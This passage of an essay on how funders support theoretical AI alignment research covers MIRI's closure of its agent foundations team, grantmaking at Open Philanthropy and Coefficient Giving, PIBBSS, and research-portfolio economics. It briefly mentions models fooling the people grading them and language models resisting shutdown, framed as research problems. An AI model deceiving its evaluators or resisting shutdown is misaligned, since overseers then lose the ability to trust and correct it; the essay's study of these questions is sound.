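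Open Philanthropy attached the same warning, almost word for word, to research on more transparent architectures, meaning language models designed to be easier to understand. That research is largely engineering, and applicants had to plan on eventually building a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public one, so the dagger was not a judgement on mathematics as such. For new plans to align superintelligence, Open Philanthropy replaced the remark about appeal with a complaint that work on the topic had not made clear progress, especially on methods that could compete with language models in their use of computing power.

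### The argument from how deep learning advanced

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI's alignment team soon afterwards, made a blunter case in 2023. He counted perhaps 300 alignment researchers in the world, against at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. He thought that hardly any of the 300 were working on the main difficulty, and that many were doing theory with little connection to real models. The field has changed a great deal since then, so his description is now out of date.

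Aschenbrenner doubted theory because basically all progress in deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had come from experiments, often from crude tricks and intuition. He regarded alignment as a machine-learning problem, so he expected it to progress the same way. He was very sceptical that MIRI's abstract work on decision theory would succeed. He was also sceptical of Christiano's research on heuristic arguments, which aims to explain formally what a network does, using arguments looser than proofs.

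The history of neural networks supports this argument. People who understood little about why the networks worked built systems that overtook decades of more principled research, and it is reasonable to expect methods that have worked so often to work again. But these people could tell whether a trick had helped by checking whether the model's score went up. Alignment researchers may not have a reliable score once a model can fool the people grading it.

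Aschenbrenner knew this. He thought that human supervision would fail for superhuman models, and he found it embarrassing that the best available plan was the AI companies' plan to improvise with help from AI systems. He proposed designing experiments that imitate the difficulty of supervising superhuman models. He praised a method for detecting whether a model is honest without relying on human judgements. Its inventors chose it because it might still work when people can no longer supervise models, and then tested it on existing ones.

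Aschenbrenner also wrote that the lack of progress on alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable, since the effort so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4. This is harder to reconcile with his view of theory, because theorists can make the same defence: most of their agendas have ten or fewer full-time researchers. His case for treating theory differently therefore has to rest on the history of deep learning alone.

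His scepticism about heuristic arguments also looks weaker in hindsight. Two years later, Open Philanthropy gave a star to estimating the probability of rare outputs, which is part of that line of research. But this also partly supports him, because the star went to the part that people could test on real models.

Some researchers have since applied the same standard to interpretability, which is already empirical. Open Philanthropy gave a star to practical uses of findings about models' internals, but noted that such methods had seldom outperformed methods that only look at behaviour. In late 2025 Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Its new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, favours problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and judges progress by results on concrete tasks. The shift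 suggests that the worry about tractability is mainly about feedback loops, because researchers can run experiments for years without learning whether the work helps make models safer.

The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from people who want more theory. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at AISI, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet launched Resolution, a large nonprofit, with several colleagues in 2026. They acknowledge that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. Prejudice against theory is an unlikely explanation, since Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory. But their test is demanding, because a theory could be correct and useful in small experiments without changing how a company trains its largest model.

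Irving, Murfet and their colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner. They think that AI systems can now speed up mathematical research, and that proofs separate real progress from apparent progress better than experiments do. If they are right, theory's past record is a poor guide to what more funding would achieve.

### Hiring people who can judge theory

An obvious reply to a funder that says it cannot judge a subject is that it should hire people who can. This answers the objection about missing expertise fairly well, but not the complaint about tractability.

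This view has also become more persuasive as budgets have grown. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. A specialist who cost $500,000 a year would take up 0.05% of $1 billion.

Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money, though. Coefficient Giving says this is the main limit on its work, and hiring a theorist as a grantmaker leaves one fewer person doing theory. The pool of qualified reviewers is so small that anyone who can judge a proposal on agent foundations has probably worked with the applicant or competes with them. Theorists also disagree about which problems matter, so a new hire might just replace the funder's uncertainty with the confident views of one school.

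A funder can also get expert judgement without hiring permanent staff. The trainees at Coefficient Giving interview outside experts when they assess a possible topic. Coefficient Giving has also begun to let specialists hand out some of its money. Its grant to Resolution, described in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to alignment researchers elsewhere.

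### After the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy closed the call in April 2025, apart from a three-month grace period for revised and late applications. Coefficient Giving may revise its ranking, since it has trainees draft sections of future calls. Its 2026 update neither repeats nor withdraws the warnings about theory.

A newer public call, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, is for founders of ambitious new AI safety organisations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams. Founders can get far more than the 2025 call typically offered, but *Project Tailwind* is not looking for lone theorists who need a salary for two years.

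Coefficient Giving's recent grants are better evidence of its current attitude than its calls are. The $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant ever, is four times what it expected to spend on all 21 areas in 2025. The grant includes $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Just 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

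Neither grant clearly reverses the judgement on agency. Resolution combines theory with experiments and wants to influence how companies train their models, which is close to what Open Philanthropy asked of theorists in 2025. Resolution includes agent foundations among its interests, but says its final portfolio will depend on which research directors join.

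## The view that theory cannot arrive in time, and the end of MIRI's theory team

MIRI's leaders still think theory is necessary, but they don't expect anyone to finish it in time. They think AI powerful enough to kill everyone will probably exist before researchers know how to align it, so the urgent job is to stop or slow its development. Open Philanthropy's concern about tractability was that a million dollars would achieve less in theory than in experiments, whereas MIRI's leaders think alignment research in general, including experiments, will come too late.

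MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out this position in a January 2024 strategy update. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wants an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects if governments later decide they must. Bourgon wrote that such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

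The argument favors slowing AI first, but theory still has value. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in 10 years without a treaty and in 40 years with one, and theorists have a 2% chance of finishing within 10 years and a 40% chance within 40. If the chance of a treaty is 5%, the chance that theorists finish in time is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 3.9%. Raising the chance of a treaty to 10% raises this to 5.8%, so campaigning for a treaty could be a good way to help theory. But about half of the 3.9% comes from futures with a treaty, and that half is lost if nobody works on theory during the extra 30 years.

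Soares and Yudkowsky also have a reason that has little to do with dates. They think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. If they are right, extra time alone would help today's theorists much less than the example suggests. One reader objected that those smarter people would surely want as much earlier work as possible to start from.

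### Mathematics from 2013

MIRI has changed direction several times. Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky then decided this was wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in catastrophic risks and clear thinking.

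In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) cut back public outreach and shifted its research towards mathematics. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing outreach with more prestige than MIRI had. MIRI also thought that good strategic and philosophical research was hard to buy, and that mathematics would win academic attention more easily, because a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours.

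One of its early problems was the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an AI that takes only actions it has proved safe wants to build a successor with the same rule. Before approving the successor, the AI has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the AI has to accept that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem blocks this step. If a system can prove "if this system can prove the statement, the statement is true", then it can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. The AI can still trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then every generation is weaker than the last.

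MIRI published its first agent foundations agenda in 2014. Its researchers later developed logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and functional decision theory, an account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices.

### The engineering programme

In 2017 MIRI made a second research programme its main focus and continued agent foundations alongside it. Soares explained in MIRI's 2018 update that the new programme's researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers to reduce errors. They hoped to build something that people could understand and align from the start. To test their ideas, they wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

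Good engineers could contribute to this kind of work, whereas MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring a rare type of mathematician. MIRI also decided to keep most new results private by default. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, too hard a subject, or a flawed underlying theory. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly for a field that works to a deadline.

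Abram Demski, who belonged to the separate agent foundations team, later wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research. He thought this slowed the research considerably, but added that some people at MIRI disagreed.

MIRI had enough money when it scaled the programme back. It had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold a winter fundraiser. The agent foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years, though MIRI made no effort to expand it. In its 2020 update, MIRI named two theoretical projects as its most interesting public work. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alex Appel, covers reasoning when the true environment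 may not be among those the reasoner considers. Both address weaknesses of idealised agents like AIXI.

### The 2024 decision

Two developments in 2023 changed the priorities of MIRI's leaders. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, and politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than they had expected. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when human-level AI would arrive. The median estimate was 9 years away and the mean 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. In its January 2024 strategy, MIRI then put policy and communication ahead of research.

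Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, dissented in a footnote. Thiergart thought MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was in research, and wanted research to remain a substantial part of its work. Some of that research could serve regulators, with the agent foundations researchers using their experience to produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation, but had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI praised the team's research in the announcement.

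Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or offering it fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity handles the money and administration for an independent group. The theorists would have run their own project on donations earmarked for it, as AI Impacts, a research group, already did under MIRI. MIRI published no detailed case against either option and said only that parting ways made the most sense. One employee explained that the leaders as a group did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee was glad that the work existed. An outside supporter who had drafted an open letter against the closure came to think that the theorists would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and choose their subjects freely.

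A shortage of money does not explain MIRI's decision to end its theory team. In December 2024 MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and again saw no need for a formal fundraiser. It planned to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. If keeping the theorists had cost a hypothetical $1 million more a year, the reserves would have lasted about 2.1 years instead of 2.4, still meeting MIRI's target of at least two. A sponsored group that raised its own donations would have cost MIRI much less. MIRI was also hiring. Harlan Stewart, who writes its newsletter, had announced in April that MIRI wanted to expand a new team working on the technical side of AI regulation from two people to between five and eight.

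MIRI's finances have since improved. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and its reserves roughly tripled. Its main work is still warning the public and helping governments prepare to halt the AI race. MIRI (2025) mentioned a small amount of in-house alignment research near the end of its appeal to donors.

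The people who closed MIRI's theory team, one of the few institutional homes for theory, believed in such work and could have afforded to continue it. Wentworth's selection model doesn't describe the closure well, since no funder had turned the team down for lack of quick results. Incentives probably mattered more afterwards, when researchers who had been on salary had to persuade funders one at a time.

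### Where the theorists went

Demski wrote his account a little over a month after losing his job. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on grant applications and looking for work. He still had no funding, but for his sanity he had mostly stopped worrying about it and gone back to research. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue working on agent foundations.

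He also set up a Patreon page, where people could pay him monthly. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his top rate to earn a salary. At $50 a month, the highest rate one early supporter could find, 100 people would bring in $60,000 a year. Demski added higher rates, and someone soon signed up for $500.

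Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) reports that in 2025 he obtained funding for that year and 2026, and he has begun seeking it for 2027. The team's closure and the search for funding took months of his time but did not push him into another field. He had a long record by then, and a newcomer with the same ideas might have fared worse.

Abram Demski's research continues the work that began with the Löbian obstacle. He asks when an agent that can change itself will keep certain properties, such as those that make it safe, and he hopes the answer will help people decide when to trust an AI system. A paper he wrote with two of his trainees treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. A later paper, which Demski calls an incremental improvement, drops that assumption and gives any action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.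 In 2026, MATS lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, a network for agent foundations, and as a mentor in the MATS programme. Applicants to work with him must be able to read and write proofs.

Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, works on how learners form concepts. Different neural networks often learn similar internal representations, which also correspond to some degree to human concepts. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) seeks a theoretical explanation for this using latent variables, which are hidden quantities that account for what a learner observes. For example, someone who sees ten thermometers rise together might posit a single temperature. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares Eisenstat's theory with Wentworth's natural abstractions. In his 2026 project update, Demski said that Eisenstat's theory gave him most of his hope that researchers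 might soon be able to describe agency and alignment formally. Shallow Review's list of work on natural abstractions includes Eisenstat's paper on the theory and another that he and Garrabrant wrote with several colleagues, on causal relations between levels of abstraction.

None of this gave the old team a new joint employer. AFFINE applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received fairly little, and the researchers have mostly sought grants separately. In 2026 AFFINE held a month-long theory seminar in the Czech Republic for 30 participants, with Demski, Kosoy and Ngo among the mentors. In its retrospective, AFFINE blames status and funding for steering newcomers towards problems on which they can quickly show results. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers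 secretly wanted. The organisers then told them instead to do ambitious theory, with no experiments and nothing they could get far with in a month.

The organisers are not an impartial source on incentives, since they need donors to share their diagnosis. However, when AFFINE asked for money to prepare the next seminar, planned for January, it proposed to pay its core team only the minimum wage for two months.

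Theorists can still join a wider community. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for the third conference on the subject, a five-day meeting for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Gretta Duleba, who had run MIRI's communications team, left that work for theory. She began full-time alignment research in January 2026 and is learning natural abstractions from Wentworth. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026), she stressed that MIRI had never completely stopped technical alignment research and would still need a technical solution because it did not want to halt AI research forever.

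### If MIRI gave up, is theory hopeless?

Many people drew that conclusion, and they had some reason to. One LessWrong commenter argued that MIRI's opinion should carry weight because it had been the first to fund AI safety research, had plenty of money left and still judged the research not worth paying for. Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work closely and had good reason to want it to succeed, so their loss of hope is evidence against expecting quick results from agent foundations as MIRI practised it.

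The end of MIRI's theory team is much weaker evidence about other theory. The commenter's opponent agreed that MIRI's programme would probably yield little, but was optimistic about natural abstractions, singular learning theory and computational mechanics, and thought that MIRI's leaders had hardly followed the last two. Even within agent foundations, *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* defines the subject more broadly than MIRI's older style of work. People also tend to confuse the two programmes that MIRI cut back. When Soares wrote "largely failed" in 2020, he meant the attempt to replace gradient descent, and he still had some hope for the theory behind it.

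The leaders' pessimism does not favour experiments over theory either. In 2020 they were already pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and by December 2024 MIRI had concluded that research both inside and outside the organisation had gone far too slowly. A funder that cites MIRI's exit as a reason to move money from theorists to people testing language models accepts MIRI's judgement of its own research but not its judgement of research elsewhere.

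The judgement also depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. According to *Views on when AGI comes*, some people should prepare for worlds in which that takes 20 or 50 years, while others prepare for the next 10. This makes sense if there is a fair chance of a long wait, but much less sense if the wait is almost certainly short.

A reader of the 2024 strategy doubted that people had tried hard enough to justify despair. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, because they were sure that absolute rest existed. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. The reader therefore wanted more people working from different starting points. However, the historical cases people remember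 tend to be those in which someone found the mistaken assumption, so they give little guidance on how often people fail to find one.

MIRI's theorists also worked on ideas that have since become standard in thinking about AI, including corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI system or shut it down. Researchers who now measure how often language models resist shutdown are studying a problem that MIRI helped to state. One MIRI employee called the agent foundations team a clear success on these grounds, and said that the larger engineering programme had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Helping to state a problem is a real contribution, but it falls well short of a method for aligning a powerful system, and Bourgon acknowledged in 2024 that MIRI, like the rest of the field, had made little progress towards one.

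## The view that funders should support a mix of theory and experiment

A funder can agree with MIRI's leaders that theory will probably fail and still want to pay for some of it. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, how suddenly AI systems will become more capable, or whether the methods behind today's models will also produce the dangerous ones. Experiments on current models may be enough if things go fairly well, but if they go badly, the field will need other work that is already under way. On this view, most money should go to work that fits the most likely picture of AI risk, and some should go to work that would be useful only if the main approaches fail.

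This argument concerns only whether theory deserves support, not why its present share is small.

### Kidd's grant to PIBBSS

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings academics from fields such as neuroscience, physics and law into AI safety through three-month fellowships and some longer appointments. Kidd, the MATS co-director, gave it $25,000 through Manifund, a platform that lets chosen individuals hand out donors' money.

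Kidd (2024), in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, argued that PIBBSS mainly supports basic research, some of it unlikely to succeed, that could be critical in three situations Kidd considers less likely. Early AI systems might be no good at alignment research, which many current plans need them to do. Soares's sharp left turn might happen. Or human-level AI might take longer than Kidd expects, which would give slow research time to finish.

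MATS's mix of basic and applied research seemed to Kidd the better strategy when considered on its own. But AI companies and MATS already supply plenty of applied work, so PIBBSS's focus on neglected ideas makes sense when the field is considered as a whole. By the same reasoning, a small donor can put all its money into theory and still bring the field closer to a sensible mix.

Kidd also said, without giving figures, that the main funders had moved towards applied research, or towards basic research useful for governance, such as tests of what models can do. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, found that in 2023 PIBBSS had received $240,000 from Open Philanthropy and $186,000 through SFF, so the large funders had not abandoned it.

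Kidd admitted not knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to defer to specialists, whom PIBBSS could provide. But Kidd had not examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants, and urged it to publish its process and invite criticism. Kidd also worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, where money is easier to find. The $25,000 was the smallest sum the project would accept, and would not quite have paid for one extra three-month fellow, which PIBBSS says costs about $30,000.

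Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had recently stepped down as its leader, replied that the change was partly deliberate. After two years she had not been entirely happy with the research PIBBSS produced. She had seen appealing theoretical projects come to nothing because they had no feedback loops. She still wanted ambitious research that starts from theory, but she wanted it to lead to testable predictions. She favoured having 10–15% of fellows do empirical machine learning and said she would start to worry above 20%.

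### OpenAI's reason

OpenAI has made a similar argument. On 19 February 2026, as Business Today reported, it announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's own alignment work relies heavily on access to its models and computing power, but that companies have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. Because progress towards human-level AI might depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, OpenAI wants to fund work that would still be useful if today's leading methods did not keep improving with scale as expected.

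Kidd mainly worries that alignment will be harder than it looks, whereas OpenAI is considering the possibility that people will build advanced AI differently from today's systems. These concerns favour different theories. Singular learning theory, for example, would be much less useful if the next systems were not neural networks, while a general theory of agents should still apply. A funder that takes OpenAI's reason seriously would need to support several kinds of theory.

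The grant is weak evidence of what OpenAI thinks of agent foundations. It left UK AISI's selection process unchanged and paid for more of the proposals experts had already reviewed, in subjects from cryptography to cognitive science. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund now totals £27 million.

### What the next dollar adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that theory proves decisive, a 30% chance that experiments do, and a 65% chance that neither does. Funders cannot decide how to divide their money from these figures alone, because the best split depends on how much the next dollar would add to each approach.

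Research usually has diminishing returns because people solve the easier problems first. Owen Cotton-Barratt has examined the claim that returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort brings the same gain. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed such a law in 1978, after observing that first-rate discoveries came at a steady pace while the resources used to make them grew exponentially.

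Suppose that if an approach is the right one, each doubling of its budget adds 10 percentage points to its chance of success. The field currently spends $100 million on experiments and $10 million on theory, and a donor has another $10 million to give.

| Use of the next $10 million | Chance it is the right approach | Gain if it is | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments, from $100m to $110m | 30% | 1.38 points | 0.41 points |
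| Theory, from $10m to $20m | 5% | 10 points | 0.50 points |
| Theory, from $20m to $30m | 5% | 5.85 points | 0.29 points |

The donor should give the $10 million to theory, and a second donor with the same amount should give it to experiments. Under this rule, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the approach's probability divided by its current budget. The best split therefore matches the probabilities, with $1 going to theory for every $6 going to experiments, so theory gets about 14% of the total.

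The best split changes easily with the assumptions. If doubling theory's budget added only 5 points, its best share would be about 8%, slightly less than the 9% it gets in the example. If spending on experiments doubled to $200 million while theory stayed at $10 million, the next $10 million for experiments would add only 0.21 points. Budgets are growing quickly at Coefficient Giving and elsewhere. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecasts that Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, will more than triple its donations this year.

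A logarithmic rule always gives theory some money because its formula makes the first dollar in an empty field enormously valuable, which is not evidence for theory. Theory's best share is zero if the first dollar spent on it adds less than the last dollar spent on experiments. This would happen if returns did not diminish. If every $10 million added 1 point to either approach's chance of success, it would be worth 0.3 points in experiments and 0.05 in theory, so experiments should get everything. Theory's best share could also be zero if theory achieved nothing below a minimum budget that the funder could not afford.

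### Why similar projects add less

Economists have studied the same problem for research in general. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, start from the fact that society benefits mainly from the best result, since solving the same problem twice adds little. A second project is therefore valuable mostly when it succeeds and the first fails.

Consider two experimental approaches that each have a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 51% if they are independent, but only 30% if they always succeed or fail together. Pairing one of them instead with a theoretical approach that has an independent 5% chance gives 33.5%. Theory is therefore the better addition only if the second experimental approach would succeed in fewer than one in 20 of the cases where the first fails. That is plausible for two methods that both rely on models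 reasoning honestly in writing, but much less plausible for experimental work as a whole.

Dasgupta and Maskin also conclude that competing teams choose projects that are too similar. Suppose one team's project has a 30% chance of winning a prize, which teams split if more than one succeeds. A second team would earn 15% of the prize on average by copying that project, but only 8.5% by trying an independent idea with a 10% chance of success. Copying pays better, even though only the independent idea would raise the chance that somebody succeeds, by 7 percentage points. This supports funders deliberately paying for variety.

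They find, however, that competition also makes teams take too much risk, which does not fit the complaint that alignment researchers avoid long shots. The philosopher Michael Strevens is more favourable to competition. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) argues that rewarding whoever makes a discovery first spreads resources efficiently among research programmes, at least in some situations.

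### Whether anyone would use the theory

A reader of Kidd's post doubted that such bets would help even in the situations they are meant for. The reader thought that all the prominent approaches to alignment depend heavily on AI improving gradually, and that companies would use them whatever the theorists had achieved, because they are many times easier. In the reader's view, people are probably fine if progress is gradual and die if it's sudden. Theory could change this only if someone found convincing evidence in time to stop, or if its methods were so good that companies preferred them anyway, and the reader considered both unlikely.

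This objection lowers theory's chance of being decisive. If companies would adopt a successful theory in only two cases out of five, that chance falls from 5% to 2%, and theory's best share in the example falls from 14% to about 6%.

Kidd replied that the speed of progress mattered less to the decision than how much time was left, and described two cases in which agent foundations would be most useful. In one, AI development stalls for years. In the other, governments impose a moratorium on superintelligence, and researchers use AI systems to work quickly on the alignment problem, with existing theory helping people check the results. The reader found the second case the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, but suggested waiting until a moratorium had provided the time. However, theorists take a long time to train. Kidd thought that people who can connect exploratory theory to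 experiments often need years to develop, and ideally 12 to 24 months of support, compared with the ten weeks of the main MATS programme.

### Proposed reforms

Several proposals would change who makes funding decisions. In a forum discussion in 2025, one participant wanted funders to rely more on experienced alignment researchers and less on professional grantmakers. Each researcher might receive five "tokens", each of which would support one person for two years with no questions asked. The researchers would judge newcomers by how their thinking developed over at least a year of occasional mentoring, and would value a penetrating criticism as much as a new idea. The participant also wanted funders to ask explicitly for work outside the established approaches.

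Another participant, who had benefited from early-career grants, answered that funders had already tried something similar. Many people who finished MATS had received money to continue, and relatively little seemed to have come of it. The first participant replied that the earlier grants fell far short of the proposal, which involved longer commitments and fewer required results.

Grantmakers' expertise seems to affect which work Coefficient Giving funds. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) reports that some areas go unfunded because the technical team lacks the time to consider them or the knowledge to tell good proposals from bad. A colleague said the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants for interpretability and theory without Mendel, who had mostly worked on unconventional mathematical theory before joining.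 Both were recruiting at the time, so they had a reason to emphasize the value of expertise, but the colleague's explanation is plausible because someone who knows a subject can evaluate proposals faster and defend them to others.

Experts could also distribute money part-time. One reader of Mendel's post had sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten suitable people, many of whom would not give up research but would be interested in part-time grantmaking. The need for reviewers is growing. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give away tens of billions of dollars.

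Letting experts decide can also make the funded projects too similar. In *Alignment Fellowship*, a prospective donor proposed paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they liked, with members of an alignment forum voting on the winners. Readers liked the freedom but warned that the vote would become a popularity contest. One suggested using prediction markets to forecast which proposals a busy expert such as Yudkowsky or Wentworth would choose. Another objected that this would put anyone who explored the experts' blind spots at a disadvantage. Someone also suggested that about ten people with different views nominate candidates, without knowing who the other nominators were, and that the donor choose among the nominees.

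Reformers also want more people who can lead research. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a 2023 discussion, Matt MacDermott proposed a "Reverse MATS", in which junior people who know the alignment literature would assist senior academics in fields such as information theory. Together they would look for a connection between alignment and the academic's field. The assistant could prevent basic mistakes, such as assuming that a trained model's goal must be whatever its training rewarded.

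Ammann, who also took part, thought that workshops and networks would matter more than the assistants. Gietelink Oldenziel said that academics come for ideas, not money. They need to see a problem that their own methods might solve. Participants also suggested an introductory course to show academics that the subject has real content.

A programme can produce mentors. PIBBSS, for example, supported Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who used computational mechanics to study language models. He founded a research organisation called Simplex and then agreed to mentor MATS participants.

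The 2023 participants agreed on a broad range of specific bets, as a venture capitalist backs many companies hoping a few succeed. Ammann wanted a wide choice of methods but a fairly narrow set of questions. People using different methods can at least compare their answers if they work on the same questions.

### Variety as an excuse for weak work

A funder that has set money aside for unlikely ideas can defend almost any weak proposal as diversification. It then learns little from failures, because it expected most of the projects to fail. Venture capitalists face the same temptation, but they eventually find out which companies made money. A theory meant for a sudden leap in AI abilities may never be tested in the situation it was designed for.

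Deferring to specialists, as Kidd did, helps only if the specialists can judge projects well. Suppose only one in five of the theory projects a funder supports is good, as with the reviewer in the earlier example who could not tell good proposals from bad. The next $10 million for theory then buys $2 million of useful work and adds about 0.13 points, compared with 0.41 from experiments. So a good case for funding theory in general doesn't justify funding every theory project available.

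Funders who look for neglected projects must also decide how much to defer to other funders' judgment. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* presents the views of a donor who prefers ambitious theory and worries little that projects rejected by other funders are bad. In the donor's experience, many of the best cheap projects go unfunded. A reader replied that neglect is some evidence that other funders saw flaws, although a funder that follows the others too closely counts the same opinions twice. The reader knew of no rule for how much to defer.

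One protection is for funders to decide theory's share before looking at the proposals, choose among them strictly, and keep the remaining money if too few are good. The readiness scale Ammann uses to describe progress could help them choose. She wants PIBBSS to take ideas from levels 1–3, where they are still raw, to levels 5–7, where they have some evidence and other researchers can discuss them. A funder could ask whether a project was moving up that scale without requiring it to be useful yet.

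Even this approach might exclude some of the best scientists. Adam Scholl, another reader of Kidd's post, asked whether PIBBSS's emphasis on quick feedback from existing AI systems would have shut out people like Darwin, Carnot or Shannon. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, thought it would not have, and would have been surprised if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the industrial advances of their day. PIBBSS also selects its summer fellows through a separate process, designed to admit riskier candidates than it accepts for longer appointments.

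## What funders pay for theory and how they judge it

The simplest way to find out whether funders pass over theory is to look at the grants they have made, but this gives only a rough answer. Funders publish their grants but rarely describe the proposals they reject, so outsiders can't compare the success rates of theorists and experimenters. Reasonable people would also disagree about which grants count as theory.

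### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for general support, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. It had formed these reservations after outside academics and its own technical advisers reviewed three papers from MIRI's agent foundations agenda. Open Philanthropy made the grant largely because MIRI had helped persuade other people to take risks from AI seriously.

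MIRI published its paper on logical induction that September, too late for those reviews. Open Philanthropy later received a very favourable review of the paper from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation who cared about AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier grant.

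The review was only one reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not normally offer any lab a comparable grant because of one such review, and that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. The review mainly strengthened the case that MIRI's work had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy had also funded several other AI safety groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others.

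The funder increased its support while most of its advisers remained unconvinced, so it was probably not prejudiced against theory. But the episode also shows that when a funder can't judge the work itself, its decision can depend heavily on one qualified reader. If that researcher had been too busy to read the paper, MIRI might have received much less for the same theorems. Eight years later, Open Philanthropy (2025) set a high bar for research on agency, partly because it still doubted its ability to judge the proposals.

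### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its recommendations and how much each panel of evaluators contributed to them. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* covers $34.33 million, all of it from Jaan Tallinn. The table lists the recipients that can best be described as doing theory. The first six are a narrow group that studies agents, goals or concepts in general. Of the other four, some combine theory with experiments, and others work on mathematics less directly related to AI agents.

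| Recipient | Main work | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| AFFINE (two grants) | Agent foundations, including work by former MIRI researchers | $244,000 |
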